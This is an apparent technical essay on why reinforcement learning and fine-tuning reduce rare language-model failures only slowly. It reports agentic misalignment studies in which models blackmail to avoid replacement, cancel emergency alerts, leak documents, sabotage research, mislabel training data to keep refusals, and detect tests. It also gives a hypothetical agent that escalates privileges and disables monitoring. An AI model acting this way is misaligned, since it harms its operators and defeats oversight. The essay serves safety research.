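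*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one type of outcome approaches certainty, a neural network's policy gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all other outcomes. The result covers language models under mild conditions. In one experiment, a small network could earn a reward of 1 for solving a maze, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under standard methods, it learned within a few updates to retreat every time and stopped solving mazes.

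Their remedy is to maximize logarithms of probabilities instead of the average reward:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

In this formula, c is the value of retreating. The logarithm keeps the gradient large when success is rare, so the policy can recover. It doesn't do the same when errors are rare, because log(1 − P(error)) is then about −P(error), and its gradient shrinks with the error rate as before. The method cut a language model's error rate on the AIME mathematics competition from 79.1% to 8.9%, but those errors were common.

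*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by looking at the variance of the reward. If a model's likely outputs to a prompt all get about the same reward, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow, even when the reward model ranks outputs perfectly. A failure with rate p and reward gap D adds only about D²p to the variance.

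*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) argues that language models rarely produce near-deterministic outputs, so gradients seldom vanish for that reason. This is true of the output as a whole, since a model may have thousands of ways to word a recipe, and differences in their scores can produce large gradients. But whether the recipe comes with an insult is close to deterministic, so the gradient for that choice is tiny.

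### Entropy bonuses and natural gradients

Entropy regularization, a common modification of policy gradient training, adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its probability is over outputs. Mei and colleagues show that this makes convergence exponential, but toward a different policy, in which each output's probability is proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its reward. The bad output ends up e^(−D/τ) times as likely as the good one, where D is the difference in their rewards. With D = 1 and τ = 0.1, that ratio is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a bad output that started at a probability of 10⁻⁹ would eventually become about 45,000 times more likely.

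The guaranteed exponential rate can also be very slow. The proof guarantees that each update shrinks the distance to the target by a fraction τh × (the smallest probability of any output). If the smallest probability is 10⁻⁹ and τh is at most 1, the guaranteed reduction is at most one part in a billion per update.

The natural policy gradient, another variant, does remove the factor p(a). It rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) shows that the logit then moves in proportion to the output's advantage alone. In the two-output example, each update would divide the odds of the bad output by e^(hD), however rare it was. The analysis assumes exact knowledge of every output's advantage, but a developer has to estimate the advantage of a one-in-a-billion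 output from samples of it, and there probably aren't any.

### From expected gradients to actual samples

Nobody can compute the expected gradient for a language model, because that would require scoring every possible output. Training therefore uses an estimate from samples, and for a rare failure that estimate is almost always zero.

Suppose the bad output has p = 10⁻⁹, h and D are both 1, and each update uses a single sample and subtracts the average reward. When the model produces the good output, the bad output's logit falls by about 10⁻¹⁸. When the model produces the bad output, that logit falls by about 1, which makes the bad output 2.7 times rarer. The expected drop of 10⁻⁹ per update therefore comes almost entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance of a drop of about 1. Each time the bad output appears, the next occurrence takes 2.7 times as long to arrive on average, which causes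 the 1/t decline. Larger batches include the bad output more often, but each occurrence has a proportionally smaller effect, so the expected drop per update stays the same.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that under sampled updates of this kind, no output's probability falls faster than 1/t, so training that continued forever would sample every output infinitely often. But these samples can accumulate slowly. If p is 1/(hDt), making a run ten times longer adds only about 2.3/(hD) samples of the failure.

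*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) measured such a decline exactly in DistilGPT2, a small language model. The model was trained on one prompt, "This man is a", with answers limited to two tokens and a reward from a toxicity classifier. Because the answers were so short, the total probability of any answer containing a word from a list of mostly swear words could be computed without sampling. Two standard policy gradient methods lowered this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. A method that deliberately sought out low-reward outputs lowered it much further without losing average reward.

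### One failure in a group of 16

DeepSeek's training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts score 1 and one failure scores 0. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the advantages are

failure: (0 − 0.9375) / 0.242 ≈ −3.87
each other rollout: (1 − 0.9375) / 0.242 ≈ +0.26

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the general formulas for two-valued rewards. With n⁺ successes and n⁻ failures, each failure gets −√(n⁺/n⁻) and each success gets √(n⁻/n⁺). They point out that GRPO's clipping, which limits changes in an output's probability, doesn't limit the advantage itself, so the first update on a batch applies the full −3.87. (The exact value depends on a convention. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations can define the group's standard deviation differently, and dividing by 15 instead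 of 16 when computing the variance gives −3.75 and +0.25.)

If none or all of a group's 16 rollouts fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such groups are common even for ordinary mistakes. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that 69% of groups of four gave no signal when training a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that developers can easily miss this because loss and accuracy curves still look stable. For a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹, the chance that a group of 16 contains one is 1.6 in 100 million. R1-Zero trained on 332,800 groups, so the expected number of groups with such a failure would be 0.005.

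Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that near-unanimous groups have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. For very rare failures, this multiplies the expected update by about √15, compared with an unscaled gap of 1. At a step size of 1, halving a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 260 million updates instead of a billion.

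Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes information about how severe a failure is. If the other 15 rollouts tie at a higher score, a failure gets the same advantage of −3.87 whether it scores 0 or −1,000. When one failure is the only difference among the rollouts, a developer therefore can't strengthen GRPO's penalty by lowering that failure's score. The robot-planning run of Liu and colleagues skips the division and compares each attempt with the average of the others. One failure among six attempts then has an advantage of −1 and the rest have +0.2, and these values would grow with the reward gap. Groups with identical rewards still contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

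A single large update is also noisy. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the −3.87 applies to the harmful step and to every harmless phrase around it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this shared advantage from GRPO's end-of-rollout reward. Text common to all 16 rollouts is mostly unaffected, because the group's advantages add up to zero and the updates to that text roughly cancel. The remaining update falls on whatever is specific to the failed rollout, including its incidental wording. With hundreds of failures, the effects of that wording would average out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes this argument about rare successes, where the learning signal often depends on one sample, and it applies equally to rare failures.

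### What a KL penalty leaves behind

The penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference's. The policy that best trades reward against this penalty has a known form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets it as a kind of Bayesian update, where the reference model is the prior and e^(r/β) replaces the likelihood.

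An exponential is never zero, so the best policy can still produce every output that the reference model can. If a bad output scores D less than the good ones, training to the optimum multiplies its odds by e^(−D/β). For a reference rate of 10⁻³ and D = 1, the residual rate is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ when β = 0.1, or about 45,000 failures in a trillion samples. When β = 0.05, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹², or two failures. A 99% chance of no failures in a trillion samples requires a rate of 10⁻¹⁴, which means the reward gap D must be at least 25 times β.

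Real settings vary widely. In one larger experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a penalty coefficient of 2 and rewards that usually ranged from −10 to 10. At the optimum, the probability of an output scoring −7, relative to one scoring +5, is only about 400 times lower than in the reference model. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and rewards of +1 and −1, for which the formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 10⁸⁶⁹. GRPO's normalization changes the exact figure, but it remains extremely large. With such a weak penalty, the optimal policy produces practically no failures, but training may not come close to that optimum.

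The formula describes the policy that training would end up with, but developers don't compute it by listing all possible responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how training samples responses from the policy, scores them with the penalty included, and updates the policy step by step. The gradient has the same form as before, except that r(a) − β × log(p(a)/π_ref(a)) replaces r(a), and it still carries the factor p(a). If training never samples a bad output, no score distinguishes that output from an acceptable one. The bad output then keeps roughly its reference rate, unless updates on other outputs generalize to it.

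### What demonstrations do to unwanted tokens

Fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't require the model to produce a failure first. For each token y in a demonstration, the loss is −log p(y). With the softmax derivative, which *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) uses in its own gradient derivation, the gradient of this loss on the logit of token k is

p(k) − 1 if k is the demonstrated token
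p(k) if it is any other token

Training subtracts the gradient, so each demonstration lowers the logit of every undemonstrated token in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the logit of an unwanted token with p = 10⁻⁹ drops by 10⁻⁹. This equals the expected drop in reinforcement learning with D = 1, but the drop from demonstrations occurs every time one is given in that context, even if the model has never sampled the token.

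Demonstrations are much better than policy gradient training at raising the probability of a rare good token. If the right token has a probability of 10⁻⁹, one demonstration raises its logit by almost the full step size, while policy gradient training would raise it by a billionth of that on average when D is 1. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) similarly contrasts REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which updates low-probability tokens only weakly, with maximum likelihood training, which tends to raise their probability. So if a model gives the wrong response in some unusual situation, a few demonstrations of the right one may correct it. But demonstrations are no faster than policy gradient training at making an already rare mistake rarer.

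Averaged over a data set, the pretraining update to a token's logit is proportional to the difference between the token's frequency in the data and the probability the model gives it. Pretraining text includes plenty of insults and bad advice. If an unwanted continuation follows one in a million similar passages, pretraining moves the model's probability of producing it toward one in a million, even if that means raising it.

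### Behaviors made of several choices

The analysis so far treats a behavior as a single choice, but a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A rate of 10⁻⁹ could therefore come from three tokens with a probability of 10⁻³ each.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a failing software test. In one of every thousand rollouts, it opens a password file that it doesn't need. In one of every thousand of those, it uses a password to give itself administrator rights. And in one of every thousand of those, it switches off a monitoring system that is blocking its fix. In ten million rollouts, the expected counts are 10,000 for the first step, ten for the first two steps together, and 0.01 for the full sequence. The disaster will almost certainly not occur in training, but thousands of the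 training rollouts will show how it starts.

If the scorer penalizes opening the password file, the relevant rate is 10⁻³. With hD at 1, halving that rate takes 1,000 updates instead of a billion, and also halves the rate of the whole sequence. The gain is larger if all three choices arise in every rollout, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, and the scorer penalizes each one. After 10,400 updates, each step has a rate of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the full sequence has a rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹³, nearly 1,500 times lower than at the start. If the scorer penalized only the complete sequence, the same number of updates would lower the sequence's rate by 0.001%.

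A scorer that checks only whether the test passes would not penalize any of these steps. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in agents that search for information, where trajectories with redundant or invalid searches get the same advantage as efficient ones if the final answer is right. If such a trajectory is the only success among 16, each of its tokens gets an advantage of +3.87, including the tokens in the redundant or invalid searches.

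Steps that slightly improve the score become more common. Suppose the opportunity to take each of the three steps arises in every rollout, and taking it raises the average score by 0.1, perhaps because extra access makes some fixes easier. The equation for p then has a plus sign, and at a step size of 1, each step's probability rises from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in about 9,000 updates. The probability of the full sequence rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, possibly before training has sampled it once. A trillion deployment samples would then contain about a million occurrences instead of a thousand.

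## High-stakes situations missing from alignment training

For a behavior that occurs only in one rare context, the overall rate simplifies to

p = f × q

where f is the context's frequency and q is the conditional rate. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives a model the chance to destroy evidence of a crime, and the model does so 20% of the time. Then f is 10⁻⁷, q is 0.2 and p is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If a million training rollouts had the same mix of situations as real use, they would contain this context 0.1 times on average. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would contain it about 250 times and produce about 50 failures a day. (This counts each message as its own conversation. At five messages per conversation, there would be ten failures a day.)

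A failure that occurs in 20% of answers in a given context is easy to find and train against once that context comes up. If training included one prompt with this context and sampled 16 answers, about three would be failures, and the chance of a mix of good and bad answers for GRPO to compare would be 97%. But a million rollouts in groups of 16 use only 62,500 prompts, and the chance that at least one of them contains the context is 0.6%.

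The relevant sample count is therefore the number of training samples in that context, which is N times the context's share of the training data. The policy gradient on choices within a context is also multiplied by f. With one penalized output and hD set to 1, as in the earlier examples, cutting q from 20% to 10% takes about seven updates if every sample comes from this context, and nearly 70 million if one sample in ten million does.

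The table compares this behavior with one that has the same overall rate but is equally likely in every conversation.

| | Equally likely everywhere | Confined to one rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Expected failures in a million ordinary rollouts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 rollouts set in the context | 0.00002 | 200 |
| Expected failures per day in deployment | 50 | 50 |

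A developer who knows the context can get 200 examples from a thousand rollouts, but there may be very many such contexts. If there were 1,000, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ and a conditional rate of 20%, deployment would produce 50,000 failures a day. A million rollouts, each on a separate prompt, would include about 95 of the contexts and miss the other 905. The model's behavior in those 905 depends on how well it generalizes from the situations in its training.

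### Why these contexts are scarce in training

Prompts collected from ordinary use contain few high-stakes situations because ordinary use contains few. Some important contexts won't be in any log yet. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, point out that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform today. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

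Developers can't safely create real high-stakes situations for training or testing. To find out whether a model would misuse control of a power grid, they would have to give it that control, and a failed test would do the same damage as a failure in deployment. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can penalize a failure only after it happens, and the first failure may already be unacceptable.

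That leaves simulations, with invented emails, fake tools and often another model playing the humans. Models can often tell these from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's range the newest model did best. Because the models were asked, these scores don't show how often they consider the question unprompted.

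Better simulations help only up to a point. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an AI company might use it internally. On ordinary coding tasks, models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the imitation gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they compared found it more test-like than real use, because the high-stakes task itself was suspicious. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if real deployment includes the same tasks, because the model would then suspect a test there too. They found no confirmed sabotage, but caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not getting caught.

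Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave differently. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots in simulation, finds no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes overall, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a test, but decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

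A simulation that the model can recognize counts here as a different context from the situation it imitates. Rollouts in the simulation measure and train the conditional rate of the behavior in that context, which may differ from the rate in the real situation.

### The 2025 agentic misalignment study

Anthropic published the best-known simulations of this kind in June 2025. It used the term "agentic misalignment" for an AI agent harming the organization it works for in order to preserve itself or achieve its goals. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers tested 16 models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model learned from company email that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept replacement or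 attempt blackmail.

In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In another, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived," most models at least sometimes canceled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

VentureBeat reports results from several variations. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have the same goals, so blackmail didn't require a conflict over goals. In a scenario about a defense contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least occasionally, even without a threat of replacement. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs cut blackmail from 96% to 37%.

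These models had all been through safety training, and nothing suggests that they blackmail ordinary users at any noticeable rate. The behavior was rare overall because the context was rare. A single group of 16 rollouts in this scenario would have revealed it. (It might not have corrected it. At a conditional rate of 96%, about half of such groups would consist entirely of blackmail, and GRPO would have nothing to compare.)

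When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was a test, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. This is a correlation, and a run that was heading for blackmail may also have been more likely to treat the scenario as real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

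### Why Claude 4 chose blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) is the best-documented attempt to trace such a failure to its source. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its alignment data consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. This had worked well for models used mostly for chat. The blackmail scenario required the model to read email and act on its own, and almost no alignment samples came from a similar context.

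Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behavior. The alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. The third possibility was that the alignment training had left a gap, in which case the model would revert to its "pretraining prior," the behavior it had learned from predicting text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. On their account, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, and many of the stories it had learned from were science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

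Several tests favored this explanation:

- Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of the company's alignment training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off. If the training had been rewarding the behavior, the rate should have risen.
- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had attached to the Claude character and carried over poorly to other AI characters.
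- Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the misalignment rate significantly, with no change to the later fine-tuning. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar dilemmas.
- Better alignment data also lowered the rate, and the gains survived further reinforcement learning. Even the baseline model, which had none of the improved data, became better aligned during that stage.

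The last two results are weaker evidence about the cause than the early plateau and the effect of the name. Good data could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. The reinforcement learning in the persistence test used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed. Together, the plateau and the effect of the name make a gap in coverage the most likely main cause.

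Other models have shown a similar gap. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. All four behaved unsafely, so their original safety training hadn't taught them to use tools safely. Further safety training made them safer, and 84% of that gain remained after subsequent training for helpfulness.

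### What repaired it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling the tests. They generated tens of thousands of honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They sampled the model's responses and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the unethical option. Its average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

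They then had the model generate new responses with added instructions to act openly, respect rules and think about its role, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored it. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

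A very different data set also brought the misalignment rate to about 1%, with far less text. It consisted of three million tokens of "difficult advice" chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no tools and no stake in the outcome. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

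| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

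The advice data contained no samples from the context under test, yet training on it changed the conditional rate there by a factor of about 20. An estimate based only on samples from the exact context can therefore be too pessimistic, because training in one context can change behavior in another.

Training on honeypots close to the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve results on Anthropic's held-out automated audits, which look for misbehavior in other situations. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

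Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents, which a model writes to resemble pretraining data. These were articles and discussions about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (These figures cover only blackmail and come from other models, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Models that were better aligned when reinforcement learning began stayed better aligned throughout. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat environments also made reinforcement learning reduce misalignment somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

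### Whether the repair extends to other missing contexts

Two other groups tested the document method on models that anyone can download. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain a set of behavioral principles, then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats that follow those principles. Misalignment in agentic scenarios fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. At that scale, neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced misalignment nearly as much. With much more chat data that included step-by-step reasoning, chats alone eventually matched the combined method on Qwen3-32B.

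Baines, Bostock and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a charter of seven rules for assigning ships to trade routes and trained models on documents about all seven. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the document training and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing any model following them.

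The effect was also fragile. When the fine-tuning examples fit both the charter and plain profit-seeking, the GLM model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of those examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter as before in ordinary chats. Baines and colleagues note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, and following a fictional shipping charter is very different from refraining from blackmail. Still, their test is closer to the problem of the 905 missed contexts than a blackmail score is, because they knew exactly which rules the training had left undemonstrated. The 53% compliance rate on those rules is a real improvement but far too low for a high-stakes setting.

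Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests. This is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, partly because it was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots similar to the tests. Anthropic also left the full results out of the model's system card, the report published with its release, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing the scenarios. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not trust the tests to represent behavior in real extreme situations. Later models' scores are stronger evidence because Anthropic stopped training on those honeypots. But Kutasov and colleagues say that a 0% misalignment rate describes performance on the current tests and doesn't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios.

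### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize this line of research. They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unconsciously prompted the behavior they hoped to see. They argue that because the blackmail scenario blocked other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model, it shows that models can produce blackmail but reveals little about how often they would do so in the real world. They add that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver in the same way without being seen as a threat to humanity.

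The 2025 study concedes part of this. It states that its experiments forced models to choose between failure and harm, that real deployments usually offer other options, and that the researchers had seen no such behavior in real use.

In terms of the formula p = f × q, the study estimated q in contexts that the researchers had built, but it did not estimate f, the frequency of such contexts. With q at 96% and 2.5 billion messages a day, an f of one in a billion would mean about 2.4 cases of blackmail a day, while one in a trillion would mean one case every 14 months. The study is consistent with either, so Summerfield and colleagues are right that it can't support a claim about prevalence. The dessert comparison is less convincing where the stakes are high, because a model that wavers between conflicting goals could do far more harm in control of an emergency alert than in a restaurant.

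Lynch, who also worked on the 2025 study, and his colleagues present their 2026 results as early warning signs, not estimates of real-world rates. They also cite a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's code contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident can't establish a rate, but it shows that an agent can turn to coercion outside a laboratory.

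Their strongest answer to the objection is a controlled experiment in which models labeled transcripts of another model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant." When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would penalize the opposite label, it was wrong 3.3% of the time on the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had received Anthropic's improved alignment training, gave the wrong label 62.2% of the time under the first prompt. A stricter definition of compliance removed most of these errors, though several Claude models then often declined to give a label.

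This scenario is much less exotic than blackmail, since AI companies already use models to label training data. It also shows how fixing a behavior in one context can leave its conditional rate high in another. However, Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that produce failures and chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Their rates are therefore not estimates of how often models fail in high-stakes contexts in general.

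### How small a rate these tests can detect

For most scenarios, Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times. In one, a research agent objects to an experiment and can secretly sabotage it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models never did. For a model with no failures in 20 runs, their 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in that context extends to 16%. If the context came up 250 times a day, as in the example at the start of this section, that model could still fail 40 times a day.

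Anthropic's repair experiments can measure somewhat smaller rates. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step in preparing the advice data, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 2%, but the difference was within the error bars. These tests can therefore distinguish 22% from 3%, but not 1% from 2%, let alone 1% from one in a million. At 250 occurrences a day, a conditional rate of 1% would still mean a failure about every ten hours.

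By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure would put the conditional failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows one failure every four days. A trillion deployment samples would contain this context 100,000 times, so a 99% chance of no failures requires a conditional rate of about 10⁻⁷. Confirming that rate takes 30 million runs without a failure, while confirming the equivalent overall rate of 10⁻¹⁴ on ordinary prompts would take 300 trillion. Knowing which context to test therefore reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of ten million, as long as the model behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

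More runs of the same scenario don't show how a model behaves in other scenarios. The suite Anthropic used for Haiku 4.5 consisted of many variants of three core scenarios. Even if those three were a random sample of all high-stakes contexts, and the model had behaved perfectly in each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such contexts that trigger failures would be 63%.

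## Whether training removes behaviors it never samples

The one-in-N threshold and the 1/t decline come from a simplified model in which every output has its own logit, but a real model's outputs share parameters. An update that makes one insult less likely will probably make other insults less likely too, including some the model has never produced. A behavior that training never samples could therefore end up with a probability far below 1/N, and this is the best reason to doubt the arithmetic.

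### How an update reaches outputs that training never sampled

When training updates the model on a sampled output a, the log-probability of any other output b changes by about

h × A(a) × (∇log p(a) · ∇log p(b))

where h is the step size and A(a) is the advantage of the sampled output. The last factor multiplies the two outputs' gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is zero if the two outputs depend on entirely separate parameters. If it is positive, penalizing a also makes b less likely. If it is negative, penalizing a makes b more likely.

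Suppose training often samples and penalizes a common failure, and a fixed share k of each drop in its log-probability carries over to a rare failure. If the common failure's rate falls from q₀ to q, the rare one's rate falls from p₀ to

p = p₀ × (q/q₀)^k

In the earlier example with hD set to 1, a failure rate of one in a hundred fell by a factor of 105 over 10,400 updates. The table shows how those updates would affect a rare failure that starts at a rate of 10⁻⁹, ignoring any samples of the rare failure.

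| Carry-over k | Rate of the rare failure afterwards | Expected occurrences in 10¹² samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09 |
| 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 98 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 630 |
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |

Even a carry-over of 0.1 cuts the rate by 37%, while direct penalties would cut it by 0.001%. Contributions from related failures add up, so two common failures with a carry-over of 1 each would have the effect shown in the first row. However, the carry-over k differs for every pair of behaviors, changes during training, and can be negative.

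It should be high when the rare failure is an unusual form of a common one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a behavior as a single unit, whatever its wording. If the behavior occurs in a share π of rollouts and scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

The report fitted the learning constant to a single run and used the equation to predict reward gains across training components that targeted different principles. The equation includes the share π, so a rare behavior still changes slowly. But an insult in a recipe chat may have a rate of 10⁻⁹ while rudeness of all kinds has a rate of 10⁻³. If the same mechanism in the model produces both, the larger rate determines how quickly training changes the insults.

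Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for how a trait's average level changes in one update. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an output's trait score and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. For a yes-or-no trait with rate p, the change in rate is p × (ω̄ − 1), where ω̄ is the average factor among outputs that show the trait. The equation allows a rare trait to become ten times rarer in one update if ω̄ is 0.1.

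Measuring ω̄ from samples requires some samples that show the trait. In their language model experiment, Soubki and colleagues drew 1,024 responses for each version of the test questions at every update. If a trait appeared in one in a million responses, a set of 1,024 would almost always include none that showed it, and the estimated change would then be zero whether the trait was disappearing or spreading.

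### Whether gradient descent dismantles unused machinery

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control," Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because it can take apart the machinery behind such a plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. Training adjusts each parameter according to its effect on performance, so nobody has to discover the plan first. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes part of this passage. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

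This argument works well for hostile planning that runs constantly and interferes with the task. How quickly training removes the planning depends on how much it lowers the score. Suppose half of all rollouts include such planning and it lowers their score by 0.1. In the two-output model with a step size of 1, the share falls from 50% to about 0.05% over 10,400 updates. If the planning lowers the score by only 0.0001, the share falls to about 38% after the same number of updates.

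The argument is much weaker for parts of the model that stay inactive during training. The policy gradient changes a parameter only if that parameter affects the probability of a sampled output. Some networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every training prompt, the gradient on all the weights into and out of it is exactly zero. Language models mostly use smoother units, for which the gradient would be tiny instead of zero.

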